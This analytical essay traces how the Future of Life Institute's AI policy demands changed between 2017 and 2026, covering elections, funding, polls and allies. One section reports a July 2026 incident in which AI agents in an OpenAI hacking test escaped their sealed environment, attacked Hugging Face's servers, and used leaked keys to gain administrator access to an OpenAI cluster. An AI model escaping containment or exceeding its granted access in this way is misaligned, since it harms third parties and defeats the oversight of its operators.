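The American midterm elections were the first large test of whether hostility to AI companies could win votes. FLI claimed victory two days later. Kleinman, its head of US policy, said voters in strongly Republican and strongly Democratic states had embraced candidates who wanted to regulate AI. He also said voters had rebuked candidates who took money from Silicon Valley without showing they were "pro-human".

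Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) supports part of this. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favour safety rules did well. But AI did not seem to decide the results outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and many of their candidates would have won without mentioning AI.

A group's record of backing winners can be misleading. If it supports ten candidates and nine of them were already far ahead, those nine wins are almost no evidence of its influence. A better test would compare close races in which AI was a major issue with similar races in which it was not, but Kleinman offered no such comparison. The results also don't measure FLI's own strength very well, because it could not endorse candidates.

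The elections may still have changed what politicians believe. A candidate who saw the industry's groups spend heavily and lose has less reason to fear them next time, whatever caused the losses. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though Trump would still have to sign it. It is less clear that such legislation would restrict superintelligence. According to WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres.

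## What changed from one demand to the next, and why

FLI's demands became stricter in only some respects between 2017 and 2026. The table compares all six demands. The entries for late 2024 and March 2025 describe essays that Tegmark and Aguirre published in their own names, so they are weaker evidence of FLI's position than the other entries.

| Demand | Whom does it address? | What is to stop? | For how long? | What would end the restriction? | Who enforces it? |
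|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Mostly AI researchers and developers | Corner-cutting on safety, an arms race in autonomous weapons, superintelligence built for one state or organisation | No period | Nothing; these are standing norms | Nobody |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories don't act | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passage of time, or confidence that the risks are manageable | The laboratories, with governments as a fallback |
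| Opposition to a US–China race, late 2024 | National governments | Deploying AGI, and developing AGI that may be uncontrollable | No end date | Quantitative evidence of safety | National regulators, later the United States and China together |
| *Keep the Future Human*, March 2025 | National governments | Models above the compute caps, and AGI without a licence | No end date | An agreement to raise the caps; for AGI below them, an approved safety case | Regulators, courts and chipmakers, later an international agency |
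| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody by name, though only governments could impose a prohibition | Developing superintelligence | No end date | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | AI companies and, by implication, governments | Developing superintelligence, self-improving AI, products that exploit children, legal personhood for AI | No end date | For superintelligence, the same two conditions; for the rest, nothing | Courts and overseers, but no named body |

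### What became stricter and what became milder

In 2017 FLI asked researchers and developers to follow a set of voluntary principles, which did not include a pause in development. It later called for a six-month pause, and by October 2025 it wanted an open-ended ban on superintelligence, which only a government could impose. The conditions for lifting the ban were also harder to meet than those for ending the pause.

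FLI's October 2025 statement applies to fewer AI systems than its 2023 pause letter did. The letter's threshold, if it still applied, would cover every leading general model now on sale, while the statement covers none of them because none outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Aguirre also loosened his proposed limits, raising his example of a training cap a hundredfold.

The ban could set developers back more or less than the pause, depending on when superintelligence becomes possible. If companies could build it in 2030 and the statement's conditions were met in 2045, the ban would delay it by 15 years, thirty times as long as the six-month pause. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, the ban would have almost no effect on developers. The leading laboratories would have lost six months of training under the pause in either case.

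FLI's demands as an organisation barely changed on enforcement. The 2025 statement is even vaguer about it than the 2023 letter, which gave governments a role if the laboratories failed to act. Only Aguirre's essay explains how to catch a developer who cheats.

### What stayed the same

FLI opposed racing throughout, but its objection shifted from corner-cutting in 2017 to the race itself in 2023. Tegmark used the phrase "suicide race" against Amodei in October 2024, but it was already in use the year before. A reader quoted it in a reply to Madhav, who had summarised Tegmark's remarks for the Effective Altruism Forum.

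FLI also kept praising useful AI. The preface to the Asilomar principles begins with "beneficial tools that are used every day". In the pause letter, FLI looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. The 2025 statement and the 2026 declaration both associate AI tools with "unprecedented health and prosperity".

Tegmark's preferred remedy has hardly changed since 2023. In an interview that September, he asked for "an FDA for AI" (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*), and he was still asking for one three years later (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). His answer about China is also the same. In 2023 he said the Communist Party was terrified that a Chinese company would build a superintelligence and overthrow it, and he compared an agreement with China to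 the nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. He repeated both points in July 2026 in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*.

In the 2023 interview, Tegmark expected safety standards to cause a pause by themselves, because companies would have to wait until they could comply. So for him, licensing, pauses and bans all make developers wait for proof of safety. The move from a pause to a ban probably seemed a smaller change to him than to others.

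### How reliable are the leaders' own accounts?

When people explain their past, they often make it neater than it was. *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, traces the Puerto Rico conference to a New Year's resolution that Tegmark made on 1 January 2015. But the conference opened the next day, with a printed programme and guests from several countries, and FLI had held its launch event the year before. Either the date is wrong or the resolution did not lead to the conference. The mistake is harmless and may be the interviewer's.

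Tegmark's account of AI progress has also shifted. In September 2023 he said that if AGI meant mastering language and common knowledge well enough to fool a human, most experts had recently thought it was decades away, "and then GPT-4 gave us that". In July 2026 he defined AGI as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human, and said that it did not exist yet. By the measure in a paper he had co-written, GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. Both definitions are reasonable, but each suited his argument at the time. In 2023 he was explaining why people should be alarmed by GPT-4, and in 2026 why there was still time to act.

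The next table lists the events that might explain FLI's demands alongside what FLI or its leaders asked for afterwards. It relies on dates because they are harder to revise than people's memories.

| Possible cause | Date | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin's gift | May 2021 | The pause letter, 22 months later |
| The release of GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | The pause letter, eight days later |
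| The end of the six months | 22 September 2023 | The licensing letter in October, and Aguirre's call for an indefinite limit in November |
| FLI's poll on superhuman AI | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | The statement, 17 days later |
| The New Orleans meeting | January 2026 | The declaration, on 4 March |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | None of the six demands |

### Faster progress and the fear of running out of time

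If FLI asked for more because AI advanced faster than it expected, its larger demands would have come soon after a surprising advance, and its leaders would have cited shorter forecasts. Both happened in 2023. But FLI published its letter only eight days after GPT-4 came out. That is very little time to write a letter, consult several outside experts and collect signatures, so FLI had probably started before the release. GPT-4 may have given FLI a threshold to use in the letter and an occasion to publish it, more than the idea for it.

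Aguirre's version of the history supports this explanation. In his 2024 talk *Ethical Horizons in Advanced AI Development*, he summed up the years from 1956 to about 2015 as "AI does not really work". He considered narrow AI solved by about 2021 and said the development of general intelligence began in about 2020. By that timetable, the Asilomar meeting took place while AI was becoming very good at single tasks, about three years before work on general systems began.

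Tegmark told Albergotti that the latest prediction for AGI was 2026, and that superintelligence might follow within a year. The 2026 date was at the early end of the forecasts. In November 2023 Aguirre cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose middle range for a "strong" form of general intelligence ran from 2026 to 2039.

The documents don't show whether Aguirre and Tegmark also came to think that AI was more dangerous, because the Asilomar principles contain no estimate to compare with later ones. By late 2023 Aguirre saw a "high probability of global loss of control" if development continued, but he added that things might then go well or very badly and that nobody really knew. Tegmark attributed the change to timing. He cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control, and said that people had worried less before because "they figured we have decades to sort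 that out".

A shorter forecast raises the risk even for someone who hasn't changed their mind about how hard AI is to control. Suppose researchers have a 3% chance each year of solving the control problem. If AGI is 40 years away, the chance that it arrives before they succeed is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 30%.

If it is five years away, the chance is

0.97⁵ ≈ 86%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why the same person could think research grants adequate in 2015 and hopeless in 2023, and why that person would then ask for time. Tegmark was still reasoning this way in June 2025, when he said that people were much closer to building such AI than to controlling it (reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025)).

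FLI may have raised its proposed limit from GPT-4 to superintelligence because, by 2025, companies had built many models more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and millions of people were using them. A demand to return to the old limit would have had few supporters. Faster progress doesn't explain the change, since someone who sees a danger approaching would normally keep the old limit or lower it.

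### The failure of voluntary restraint

FLI was appealing to governments before the six months proposed for the pause ended in September 2023, which suggests that the pause's failure did not cause it to turn from companies to governments. The pause letter gave governments a role, and FLI published seven recommendations to them in April, three weeks into the six months. Its licensing letter did come after the failure, in October.

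Tegmark also denied that the failure surprised him. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he told Albergotti, and he told The Guardian (2023) much the same that week. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He was probably telling the truth, since the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring had not expected a pause either. Still, the claim was convenient after the request had failed, especially since FLI had complained in May that there was no hint of a slowdown.

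The letter's failure still helped FLI's argument. Tegmark told The Guardian that executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", which implies that someone outside the industry has to stop them all at once. Musk had described this pressure in 2017, as Conn reported, but that was one man's opinion. After the letter, FLI could point out that no leading laboratory had followed a public request with tens of thousands of signatures.

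Disappointment explains Aguirre's next step better than progress in AI does. On 17 November 2023, less than two months after the pause would have ended, he wrote that people should not build superhuman general AI, "Not now, perhaps not ever". He still used GPT-4 as his reference point, as the pause letter had, so no newer model had prompted the change. He may also have wanted an indefinite limit all along. His essay needed only his own agreement, whereas FLI had written the letter to attract many signatories.

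FLI then waited almost two years before asking for an open-ended ban in its own name. By the end of 2023, the pause had failed and Aguirre already held these beliefs, so neither can explain the delay.

### Buterin's gift

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Vitalik Buterin an enormous number of coins as a publicity stunt. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reported that he transferred more than 50 trillion of them to an Indian relief fund that May. He gave another portion to FLI, which raised about $500 million from it. Buterin had expected that portion to raise between $10 million and $25 million because so few people were trading the coins, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*.

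At FLI's 2025 spending rate of $46.2 million a year, $25 million would last about six and a half months and $500 million would last nearly 11 years.

There is little sign that FLI's earlier donors held it back. Musk, its largest early donor, signed the pause letter. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to fund both early conferences, was himself arguing for a limit on compute by 2023. FLI did become bolder after it had enough money to do without them, but it had that money for almost two years before it asked anyone to pause.

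Buterin, the donor who did object, wrote in March 2026 that FLI had won him over with a roadmap covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work for peace and better public knowledge, but had since turned to political and cultural campaigning. He feared that such well-funded campaigns could produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that FLI justified the shift by saying that AGI had changed the situation since 2021 and that FLI needed to counter the AI companies' lobbying money.

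Buterin had given the money outright, so FLI could ignore his complaint. The gift explains how FLI could afford advertising in five states and grants to other campaigners, but not why it wanted a ban. Buterin did not object to the ban itself. In the post containing his complaint, he also praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes the ban.

### Polls and new allies

Perhaps FLI's leaders had wanted a ban for some time and waited until it was politically possible. Public opinion can't have been the main obstacle. In September 2023, Tegmark cited a poll in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and two months later Aguirre wrote that a strong majority opposed building machines smarter than people.

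FLI's poll came too late to have prompted the statement. The pollsters finished on 5 October 2025, and more than 800 people had signed the statement by its launch on 22 October, so FLI must have settled the wording some time before. FLI's index of open letters gives the statement's date as 22 September. If that is when FLI settled the wording, it did so a week before the first poll interview. FLI published the poll results on 19 October, three days before the launch, which suggests that it wanted them for publicity.

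The timing doesn't fit for most of the allies either, since the New Orleans meeting that Nguyen described took place more than two months after the statement. FLI may have sounded out Bannon and others privately in 2025, and if so, their interest could have encouraged it. But the public coalition formed after the statement, and it explains the declaration's principles on children, work and personhood much better than it explains the ban.

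Tegmark's October 2024 plan would have allowed AGI once developers proved it safe, whatever the public thought. A year later FLI added "strong public buy-in" as a separate condition, which suggests that public opinion had become more important to it. A ban that can be lifted only with the public's consent is easier to defend when polls already show that most people are worried.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

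In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, within a day of getting in, the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken full control of one. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most stopped suddenly on 12 July for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

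OpenAI had still not noticed when other agents, in a separate test, found keys that the first group had left in shared storage and used them to get administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. That set off an alarm on 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that they were its own (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)).

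FLI used the incident immediately. Its newsletter *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) stressed that nobody had asked the agents to do this. On Democracy Now!, Tegmark described the attack as a "canary in the coal mine" and called for a red line against recursive self-improvement. An FLI employee also signed a letter asking the Trump administration to investigate, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI policy leaders urge Trump administration to investigate OpenAI security incident*.

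The break-in didn't prompt any of the six demands, because the last of them came out four months before it. It also can't fully explain the campaign against self-improvement, because the declaration had already opposed AI that improves itself autonomously, and FLI had welcomed Anthropic's warning on the subject in June. The incident gave FLI a real example of what it had been predicting, at a time when legislators were paying attention.

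The computer scientist Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, recounts a debate in which he and Tegmark disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error caused the incident. It could easily be both, since the agents did something their operators had not intended, and the operators had left gaps and failed to watch. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, whereas FLI's newsletter had said they wanted to steal answers. In both versions, the agents were pursuing a better result in a way nobody wanted, which is the kind of behaviour FLI fears in more capable systems.

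Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. A rule limiting access might have prevented the attack, which is FLI's best evidence of danger. The ban FLI proposed in 2025 would not have prevented it, because the agents were nowhere near superintelligent by FLI's definition. FLI's 2023 request that companies not train systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have covered the agents, since they were far more capable than that.

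### Did the aim change at all?

One could also argue that FLI has always wanted AI that benefits people and stays under their control, and has changed only its methods. On this reading, it tried persuasion in 2017, public pressure in 2023 and then the law, as each earlier method proved too weak. FLI encourages this view. In December 2026 the description of its home page still called FLI "best known for developing the Asilomar AI governance principles", although the page itself now opens with the slogan "Fighting for a human future".

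Much of the evidence fits this reading, including the unchanged sentence on human control and the consistent praise for tools. But an aim this general is compatible with almost any AI policy. Amodei, who runs a company that FLI's leaders want to stop, also wants AI to benefit people and stay under control. The reading is informative only if it covers more specific goals, and one of those did change. In 2017 FLI and its guests said people should develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. By November 2023 Aguirre thought people should perhaps never develop it.

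Even he wrote, in the same essay, that people could always choose to build such systems later, once they judged them sufficiently safe and preferably had proof. Tegmark has spoken of building superintelligence safely in 20 years. The two men may well disagree about whether it should ever be built, but FLI's statement doesn't require them to settle that.
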